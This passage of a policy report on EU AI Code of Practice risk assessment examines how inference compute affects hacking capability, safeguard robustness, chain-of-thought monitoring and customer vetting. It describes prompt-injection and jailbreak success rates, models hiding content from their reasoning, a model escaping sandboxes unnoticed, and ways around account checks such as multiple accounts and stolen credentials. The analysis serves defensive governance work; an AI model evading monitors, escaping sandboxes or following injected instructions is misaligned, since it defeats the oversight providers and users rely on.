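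If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the provider should report the score as a lower bound and estimate how much higher it could go. Suppose the success rate is 20% at 25 million tokens and 25% at 50 million. If each further doubling also adds five points, the rate reaches 35% at 200 million. This estimate fails when every run scores zero. Someone who tested a model on The Last Ones with only 10 million tokens would have seen no completed attack and had no trend to extend. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, but until these are reliable, the provider should widen its safety margin.

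The provider can also limit how much compute each client may use, so that no client can use more than the amount tested. The limit is weak if clients can open several accounts, and it has no effect on published weights. More compute can change how well refusals and filters work, so the provider has to test those with the larger amount too.

### The gap between training thresholds and inference compute

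Under the AI Act, only training compute counts towards the presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this could miss dangerous models. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold, performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

Ord cites an estimate from Epoch AI that ten times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference compute would then be worth about 80 to 10,000 times more training compute, a range that includes the 1,000 assumed in Ord's example. Running a model with that much inference compute for millions of users would be extremely expensive. But someone who wants information about a biological weapon needs only a few good answers, and could afford to use far more compute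 on those.

Ord does not conclude that the threshold should be dropped, because the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute. These models benefit from inference compute too, and performance often levels off after inference compute increases by a few orders of magnitude. The later measurements support this argument. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck on The Last Ones however many tokens it had left. More inference compute may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak models. But the tests compared newer models with older ones, not models with different amounts of training compute, so they don't settle the question.

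Models have become better at hacking with a fixed inference budget, and also better at using a larger one. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months with the budget held at 2.5 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Ord's argument was partly about a future in which the underlying models improve slowly and most progress comes from inference, which has not happened in hacking.

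Training compute has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi follows Ord in criticising governance centred on training and proposes reforms. Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to use large amounts of inference compute. This would catch more of the relevant models, but it would complicate a rule whose main advantage is that it's easy to apply.

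The alternative is to classify models by their capabilities, tested with a large inference budget. Article 51 already allows the European Commission to do this, but somebody would first have to run the expensive tests on models below the threshold. The chairs of the Code's drafting group had the opposite worry, that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover too many models. Capability tests could help with both problems.

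The Code partly closes the gap for models already in the class, because a rise in inference compute can trigger lighter tests under Measure 1.2 and an update to the Model Report under Measure 7.6. A provider that adds a setting for much longer reasoning should therefore check whether its earlier tests still cover what the model can do.

Neither measure sets a number of tokens, and neither clearly covers a client who makes more attempts because prices have fallen. The provider has changed nothing in that case, but an attack that used to be too expensive may have become affordable. Measure 7.6 could still apply, because it also lists developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests, and a large fall in prices could be one.

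A provider could avoid the ambiguity by stating in the Model Report the largest budget it tested and what that budget cost. It could then say that its justification would no longer hold if, among other conditions, the cost of a 100-million-token run fell below a stated price. The provider can check this without knowing anything about its clients.

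## How inference compute strengthens or weakens safeguards

More inference compute helps a model with harmful tasks, but it can also strengthen or weaken the safeguards against them. A model that reasons for longer before answering has more opportunity to check a request against its rules. But it also writes more text that could contain something harmful, and when it acts as an agent, it may take more steps that an attacker can try to influence.

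### More reasoning can help a model follow its rules

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI study of how inference compute can strengthen safeguards. The researchers tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before they answer, and varied how much reasoning they requested and how much effort the attacker made. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

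Most of the tests used unambiguous rules. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, the model had to answer a question from a web page into which the researchers had inserted hostile instructions. With the attacker's effort held constant, the success rate of attacks on the maths problems generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The success rate of attacks through web pages reached zero in most settings.

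Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, for example on extremism and self-harm. They attacked the model at five reasoning levels without knowing which one was in use. The researchers then tried each successful attack at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
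| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the average numbers of attempts would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest reasoning level and 4% at the highest. There were only 20 successful attacks per level, so the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 probably mean little. Testers needed more attempts when the model reasoned more, but they still succeeded at every level.

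Zaremba and colleagues also found several exceptions, including that more reasoning did little where the rules were ambiguous. Much information has both harmful and legitimate uses, and an automated attacker soon found a version of most requests that looked acceptable, however long the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this partly to their grading, which counted some answers as harmful that the model's own rules may have allowed.

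An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a provider can watch for it because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. At every level of inference compute except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case, perhaps because the model got stuck in an unproductive loop.

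These exceptions fit the conditions that Zaremba and colleagues set out for a safe answer. The model must separate instructions from other text, somebody must have written rules that settle the case, and the model must know those rules and apply them correctly. In their experiments, more reasoning helped the model apply the rules, but it can't supply a rule that nobody has written.

### Longer reasoning can expose more to attack

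Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting a model off when it reached its budget and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

The first evaluation covered only the models' final answers. QwQ-32B ignored hidden instructions in about 35% of cases with 100 reasoning tokens and in about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping a secret contained in its instructions also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to how models handled openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

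The results reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning text itself. One model's score on hidden instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Some of this decline is due to the measure, because a longer text has more chances to reveal something forbidden. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such token would be 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

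The harm from unsafe content in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. If the reasoning reveals a password to the attacker, the password is compromised even if the final answer omits it. Dangerous instructions are as useful to the attacker in the reasoning as in the answer. But a hidden command that appears in the reasoning and doesn't affect the answer may have done no harm.

Many providers therefore hide the reasoning from users, but they can't do this once the weights are public. Hiding it also doesn't always work. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

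Hiding the reasoning also does not prevent harmful actions that the model takes while it reasons. In a test of unsafe tool use, Phi-4-reason's safety score fell from 100% to about 87% as the limit on its reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, only a prompt saying that it could call them, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents. It does show that testing only the final answer can miss harm that occurs during the reasoning.

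### Why the findings conflict

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) questions whether models deliberate about safety at all. In tests of four open reasoning models, a simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the start of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, so guessing scores 50%.) Once the model had written about a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

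Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning on and off. For 70–97% of prompts, the usual response stayed the same. Where it changed, three of the models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while the fourth refused more of both. None improved on both kinds of request. A test with only harmful requests would have made reasoning look like a clear safety gain for the fourth model.

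The studies' results may differ because the models had different things to work out. In the tests where reasoning helped most, the instructions stated which text to ignore, so the model could check its plan against a clear rule. An openly harmful request gives the model less to work out, and a request that may be legitimate has no clear answer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning improved refusals when the model had to infer the harmful purpose, although some answers were still unsafe.

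The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused an attack than when they gave in. That share fell as the attacks became more complex. This is a correlation, but it suggests why a larger token budget can fail to help. The model may spend the extra tokens on doing the task rather than on deciding whether to do it.

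The benefit of extra inference compute also depends on how well the model already resists attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most. Providers therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will make a weakly protected model safe.

VentureBeat reports Anthropic's May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, hidden instructions succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. Adding safeguards cut this to 0.5%, and also turning reasoning off cut it to zero. The safeguards mattered far more than the reasoning setting, and a difference of half a percentage point is too small to show that reasoning is harmful in general. But it is a reason to test safeguards and reasoning settings together rather than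 assume that more reasoning is safer.

### When a client shortens the reasoning

Clients often set a model's reasoning effort themselves. Educative's *Extended Thinking and Prompt Injection Defense*, a course for developers, shows a request to Claude Opus 4.8 in which the developer sets the effort level. Reasoning tokens cost money and slow the response, so a client has good reason to lower the setting. If tokens cost $10 per million and a bank cuts its assistant's reasoning from 4,000 to 500 tokens per question, it saves $35,000 on a million questions.

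The customers may notice no difference, since most questions about lost cards are easy. But a safeguard that the provider tested at the higher setting may not hold at the lower one. QwQ-32B failed to ignore hidden instructions in about 25% of cases at 16,000 tokens and 65% at 100, so the failure rate at the lower setting was about 2.6 times what a test at the higher setting would have shown. The gap may be much smaller in current commercial models, but the provider would have to test them to find out.

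Some safeguards depend more than others on the model's inference compute setting. Trained refusals can change with the setting because they are part of how the model responds. A filter that checks the user's request before it reaches the model should work the same way at every setting. A filter that checks the model's answers may receive different answers when the model reasons less, so the provider has to test the filter and the model together.

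The provider could also refuse to combine its lowest setting with risky tools, such as a command line. On its own servers, it can count how often clients use each setting without reading their data, because the setting is part of the request. It can't do either of these things when people download the weights and run the model themselves.

The Code lists an increase in inference compute as one reason to update the Model Report, but a decrease can matter just as much if the provider's case for safety relies on the model reasoning about its rules. A provider could therefore run one of its lighter tests before lowering the default amount of inference compute.

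### Reading the reasoning as a safeguard

Written reasoning can also reveal what an agent is about to do. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In one common method, a second model reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. The provider can do this even if it hides the reasoning from users.

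OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. A client that shortens the reasoning to save money may therefore weaken the monitoring as well as the refusals. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it clears, so a monitor that raises an alarm every time scores zero.

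Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the model having to write its reasoning down. In its January 2026 *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, still expected standard models to need written text for long sequences of reasoning in the near future. It warned that monitoring would miss harms that don't require complex reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called the opportunity to monitor models this way "fragile".

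By December, models could do much more without writing out their reasoning. AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, and its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

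A monitor could thus miss a plan that takes a skilled person half an hour to work out, if the ability carries over from mathematics. It would still see much of a long cyberattack, because the agent has to run commands and read the results. But monitors that see only actions have also become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor did, however, catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

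Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so more successfully than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests show that models can do this when asked, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated the causes of both trends. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes in architecture and as the base model, the model before any further training, got better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and training on text from other models could each increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more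 intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

Part of this conflicts with an earlier OpenAI study, which found that models had little control over their written reasoning and that training after the base stage reduced that control. Such training normally includes reinforcement learning, so the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on how a company carries it out. The study also found that control fell as models reasoned for longer, which agrees with AISI's observation about very long texts.

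Better text prediction can make a model's reasoning harder to read, but it also makes a base model more capable, so providers can't easily give it up. They can at least disclose the loss of readability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Other monitors don't rely on written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. These probes read the numbers inside the model as it runs, which OpenAI can access on its own servers but API clients cannot. A downstream provider monitoring its own agent can therefore use only the agent's actions and whatever reasoning the provider receives.

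### When repeated attempts have consequences

A safeguard that fails rarely can still fail for someone who keeps trying. Suppose a trained refusal and a filter together fail on average once in 1,000 attempts. A user who can make 1,000 independent attempts without consequences has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose the provider has a 20% chance of flagging each attempt and closes the account at the third flag. The user gets 3 / 0.2 = 15 attempts on average, and the chance of success before the account closes is about 1.5%. The refusal and the filter are as strong as before, but the user has far fewer chances to get past them.

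The user can regain those attempts by opening new accounts. With 67 accounts, the user gets about 1,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is again 63%. The account rule therefore offers little protection if opening an account takes a minute and an email address, and much more if identity checks stop the same person from returning.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that successes and flags are independent of one another. It also assumes that a flagged attempt can still succeed, that the provider closes an account as soon as an attempt is flagged, and that the provider doesn't notice when one person holds several accounts. If it did, the user would need more than 67 accounts.

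In practice, repeated attack attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 without added safeguards, hidden instructions succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, success within 200 would have been practically certain. The actual rate was probably lower because the targets differed in difficulty.

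A user may also learn which requests work. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. It also reports that every system they tested remained vulnerable. Someone who has found such a method may need only one attempt and one account to get past the safeguards.

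The reasoning setting also affects how many accounts an attacker needs. If a lower setting raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of a failure per account doubles to about 3%, and about 33 accounts give a 63% chance of at least one failure. A provider that tested only the higher setting would overestimate the number of accounts needed by a factor of two.

The provider also has to consider innocent clients. If it wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an innocent client will reach a third flag after 3,000 requests on average. A bank's assistant could send that many in a morning. For large clients, the provider needs a rule based on the rate of flags, or a person to review the case before it closes the account.

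### Testing safeguards under Appendix 3.3

Appendix 3.3 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, requires providers testing safeguards to consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people have got around them or could do so, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The appendix does not mention inference compute, but Recital (b) includes compute in the assessment because it can affect safeguards. A test at a single reasoning setting is therefore hard to defend if clients can choose among five.

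To find out whether safeguards work as planned, the provider has to test them together. If the model fails to refuse in 1 of 50 attempts and a filter misses 1 in 20 harmful answers, multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same wording gets past both safeguards, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 50. A test of the account rule should also let testers open new accounts, as a determined user would.

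Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 15,000 for five reasoning settings. A provider that tests fewer settings should include the default and at least one other intermediate setting as well as the lowest and highest, because attacks may succeed most often in between. In some of the maths tests by Zaremba and colleagues, attacks became more successful as reasoning increased from a very low level, and only then less successful. With too little reasoning, the model could not follow the attacker's more complicated instructions.

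Thousands of runs with known attacks can't show how a safeguard will hold up against new ones, so the provider also needs testers who adapt their methods to each setting. Test results also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in a general test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Safeguards that monitor a model's written reasoning may be getting weaker over the same period. If the provider relies on such monitoring to justify accepting a risk, Appendix 3.3 requires it to consider how likely that weakening is. The provider should also repeat the test with each new model before counting on the same protection.

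## Checking who the clients are

A provider needs a way to know who its clients are, because closing the account of someone who keeps attacking a model achieves little if that person can open another. Banks have the same problem with money launderers, and AI companies have borrowed both the banks' solution and its name, "know your customer" (KYC).

Identity also matters because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a company repairing its software or from someone preparing to attack it. A filter based only on the request can't distinguish these cases. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats risk as depending on the user's expertise, intent and laboratory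 access as well as on the AI's capabilities.

The Code never uses the term KYC. It comes closest in Measure 5.1, where Samwald and colleagues list limiting API access to "vetted users" as one example of a safety measure but don't explain what the vetting should cover. The second draft would have made providers collect information on how clients used the model, which is closer to what banks do after a customer has opened an account. The final text lets a provider choose other safeguards and not vet clients at all. But if the provider's case for accepting a risk depends on vetting, it must test the vetting like any other safeguard.

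### How banks check their customers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) uses the rules against money laundering, which include "know your customer" (KYC) checks, as a model for AI. Suppose a bakery wants to open a bank account. The bank confirms that the company exists, finds out who owns it and refuses if the owner is on a sanctions list. It also asks what the account is for. The bakery says it expects to take in €40,000 a month and pay suppliers and staff, and the bank can compare later activity with that. If the ownership were hard to trace, the bank would ask for more evidence before agreeing.

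One month, €900,000 arrives from a foreign company and leaves the next day. The bank's software raises an alert, and an employee investigates and may report the customer to the authorities. Feldman and colleagues stress that a bank needs both the early and late steps. If it only checks identity, it misses gradual misuse, and if it monitors behaviour without knowing its customers, it can't trace the misuse to a person.

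An AI provider can copy the first steps of a bank's client checks almost unchanged, by checking documents, consulting sanctions lists and applying stricter checks to clients who want riskier capabilities. Spotting and stopping suspicious activity is harder to copy. A bank can see each payment's amount, sender and recipient, and a bakery's turnover is fairly predictable. A software firm's normal use of a model is harder to define, because it may include both writing invoices and probing its own network for weaknesses. A provider also can't take back an answer, whereas a bank can sometimes stop or recover a suspicious payment.

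Banks are also legally required to carry out these checks, and they have official channels for sharing information about suspicious customers. AI providers mostly write their own rules, and someone banned by one company can try another.

### What the companies check and what approval opens

OpenAI and Anthropic both run general identity checks and separate programmes for security work:

| Scheme | What the company checks | What approval opens |
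|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Business records, a person's government ID, or both | Certain models, features and programmes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | For individuals: government ID, minimum age of 18, paid plan and hardware security key | Fewer refusals in defensive security work, but not on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with stronger verification and access controls | Specialised hacking models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
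| Anthropic identity verification | Government ID and possibly a live selfie; registration details for organisations | "Certain capabilities", which Anthropic does not list |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Identity, a description of the security work and a declaration about security controls | Fewer blocks in security work, at three levels |
| Anthropic Project Glasswing | Anthropic selects organisations, which must meet its security requirements | Claude Mythos Preview |

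OpenAI started verifying organisations in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that one government ID could then verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Getting 67 verified accounts within a year would have required about 17 people's IDs. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation, so 67 accounts would require 67 people. OpenAI may also check a business against official registers and ask how it intends to use the models.

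Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, goes further by changing what the model will do. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, along with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Even after approval, the standard safeguards apply until somebody at the client switches the access on.

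For risk assessment, each tier is a separate product, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are. Tests run with every safeguard on cover ordinary clients but not Red clients.

According to *Real-time cyber safeguards*, Anthropic's programme has also moved from one level of access to three, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Companies that use the API can apply for any level, but individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

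Project Glasswing was much narrower at the start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's attempt to reach as many defenders as it could verify. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to around 200 (9to5Mac, 2026).

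Anthropic chose its partners as much for what they protect as for who they are. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible basis for deciding who should find their own weaknesses first, but it doesn't show that everyone inside those organisations is trustworthy. If each of the 200 partners gave 50 employees access, 10,000 people would have it, and two of them would be willing to misuse the model even if the rate were only one in 5,000.

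### When the check asked the wrong question

A client-checking scheme provides only the information it was designed to collect. The US export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 restricted access by nationality. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that they covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

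Access returned first for a small group of known clients. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government initially let Anthropic provide Mythos to just over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5's general users had to wait until the controls were lifted.

A passport check on every account holder would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use a model through another company's software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advised Anthropic's customers, as well as AI developers, to consider whether they need nationality controls for their own users. A provider that foresees a restriction based on nationality would have to arrange these checks with its clients in advance.

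### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

Feldman and colleagues propose a three-tier scheme for biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. The scheme starts by checking who the user is, because filters are weak in biology. A filter can compare a designed protein with known pathogens, but it will miss a danger that resembles nothing known, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a design whether it would cause disease.

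In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution. The institution confirms who the researcher is and what the project is for, and the company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust. The company can be lenient for a small protein model and strict for one that designs whole genomes. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them. If an institution keeps vouching for people who misuse the tool, everyone it vouches for can lose access.

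The second tier screens what the tool produces. Suppose two researchers generate sequences that resemble parts of an influenza virus. One declared a vaccine project, so a reviewer lets the work continue. The other claimed to be studying the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and the mismatch leads to a closer investigation. The host can respond differently to the same sequence because it knows what each researcher said they would be doing.

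The third tier looks for patterns over months, such as repeated flagged results. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend access. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a list of people and institutions they have excluded, so that a banned user can't simply move to another tool.

The design is plausible, but it comes with no trial and no estimate of how many misusers it would catch. It also fits a restricted biology tier of a general-purpose model much better than the model as a whole. Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside biological research have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic agent, and they contrast these tools with general language models, which a large part of the population uses legitimately. Nobody could vouch for all of those users the way a university can vouch for a virologist.

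Someone also has to pay for hosting. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing infrastructure to developers who manage access properly. This would help academic groups for whom publishing the weights is the cheapest way to share a tool.

Under an earlier proposal, companies that rent out computing power would check their clients. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make sure these companies keep records, report high-risk cases and identify clients who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Their scheme was aimed at developers of dangerous models, while an AI provider's KYC check is aimed at users.

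### How people get past the check

A verified client often serves people the provider knows nothing about. A bank may be entirely trustworthy, for example, but its customers type the questions into its customer-service assistant. In Daybreak, OpenAI forbids approved clients to resell their access, pass it on or build it into a product for outsiders, and refers those who want to do so to a separate partner programme. This rule is workable for a few specialised tiers, but it would make no sense for the ordinary API, whose purpose is to let companies build products for other people.

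When a model is sold through a cloud reseller, its provider may depend on the reseller to check who the clients are. The criminal group in the earlier example opened ten accounts on a reseller's platform under different company names. The business register might show that all ten companies were a month old and had the same director, but the reseller would have to check it. OpenAI warned in April that it may limit its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using them and why. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* likewise restricts the programme on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, to customers with an additional set of safeguards.

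Criminals can also take over an account that has already passed every check. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that they "just hijack the credential". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the control that ties a real person to the account from the one that protects each later login. OpenAI announced the login control for 1 September 2026 and later gave existing individual members until 1 October. These members need a physical security key, which is much harder to steal through a fake login page than a password.

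The key protects a person's login, but software that uses the API identifies itself with a string of characters, which a thief can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its most restricted models, OpenAI therefore also requires API requests to come from network addresses that the client has registered. A thief then can't use a copied string from their own computer, but can still use it from a hacked computer on the client's network.

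None of this stops a legitimate holder from selling access. The seller can hand over the security key or pass on the buyer's requests. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. An assessor can use resale prices to estimate the cost of getting past the check. At an assumed $100 per verified account, the 67 accounts would cost $6,700, which a criminal group with a $10,000 budget could afford.

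Finally, a client whose identity and job are genuine may still intend harm. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state can set up a front institution, and that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders who misuse a tool slowly and carefully.

Because of these limits, a provider assessing a vetted tier can reasonably assume fewer misusers in its risk scenarios, but it should assume that those who remain are more capable. Suppose 100 people with bad intentions apply and the check stops 90 of them. The ten who get in are unlikely to be typical of the original hundred. They are the ones who could buy an account, forge documents or get hired by a trusted institution.

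### When anyone can download the model

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer check who uses the model, but it can still change the model before release. One example listed in Measure 5.1 is filtering the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

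The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but eliminated only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one. The rest of the gain probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Removing the material has the advantage of affecting every copy of the model, whoever downloads it. But users can train the model on such material again, so a provider that relies on this measure should do this retraining itself before release and report the resulting score.

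Measure 5.1 also suggests holding back the weights at first. A provider can use that time to see what clients do with the hosted model before making the irreversible decision to publish them. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after releasing the model on 23 October, which is a short time for this.

After a model is published, any remaining checks on clients fall to parties other than its developer. A company that hosts the model for others can still verify its own clients. So can a company that rents out chips, as Egan and Heim propose, but a compute threshold meant for training would miss most attackers. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The complete attack on The Last Ones that used the fewest tokens required 30 million. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the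 AI Act's 10^25 threshold.

Biological weapons are subject to a later check, because someone who designs a dangerous sequence still needs the physical DNA. US guidance from 2024 calls on the companies that make it to screen orders and verify customers, though Feldman and colleagues warn that a user could order from a company abroad. Hacking requires no such purchase, so the main remaining protection is the victim's own security. The UK centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is fairly encouraging.

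Vetting clients also does less to reduce risk if attackers can use a free, downloadable model for the same attack, because refusing them access mainly leads them to use that model instead. Vetting is most useful while the provider's model is clearly more capable than the downloadable ones. In its Model Report, the provider could state that vetting will count for little once a comparable open model is released.

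### Exclusion, market power and privacy

Checks also keep out honest people. In the example with 100,000 applicants, about 2,000 honest ones would lose access, or 22 for every attacker stopped. OpenAI's Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI neither explains failed verifications nor lets its support staff overturn them. An error in its verification process also led OpenAI to remove access from some individual members, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. One user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, describes being refused after a successful ID check, though a single post can't show how common this is.

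The companies can reply that people who fail the check keep access to the ordinary models. Feldman and colleagues add that researchers already need approval for much of their work, and that banks check every customer without halting payments. But the comparison with banks also supports the critics, because EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account, and there is no equivalent right to use AI models.

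OpenAI says it aims to use "clear, objective criteria" and avoid deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Yet for Daybreak it now weighs, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion requires a judgement about usefulness, and an established company will meet it more easily than an unknown researcher.

Letting a company choose who gets access also raises an objection about market power. The launch partners in Glasswing included some of the world's largest technology companies, which got a head start in securing their products. A small security firm that wants to build a product on OpenAI's strongest hacking models depends on OpenAI to admit it as a partner. Anthropic can fairly answer that software used by hundreds of millions of people is a reasonable place to begin, and that Glasswing's later partners included non-profit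 organisations. This is a better reason for restricting access at first than for letting the company choose permanently. Publishing the criteria for access and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company would meet much of the objection.

Governments can also use client checks to control who has access to a model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". A more precise check would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but it would also have made it easier to exclude only Europeans.

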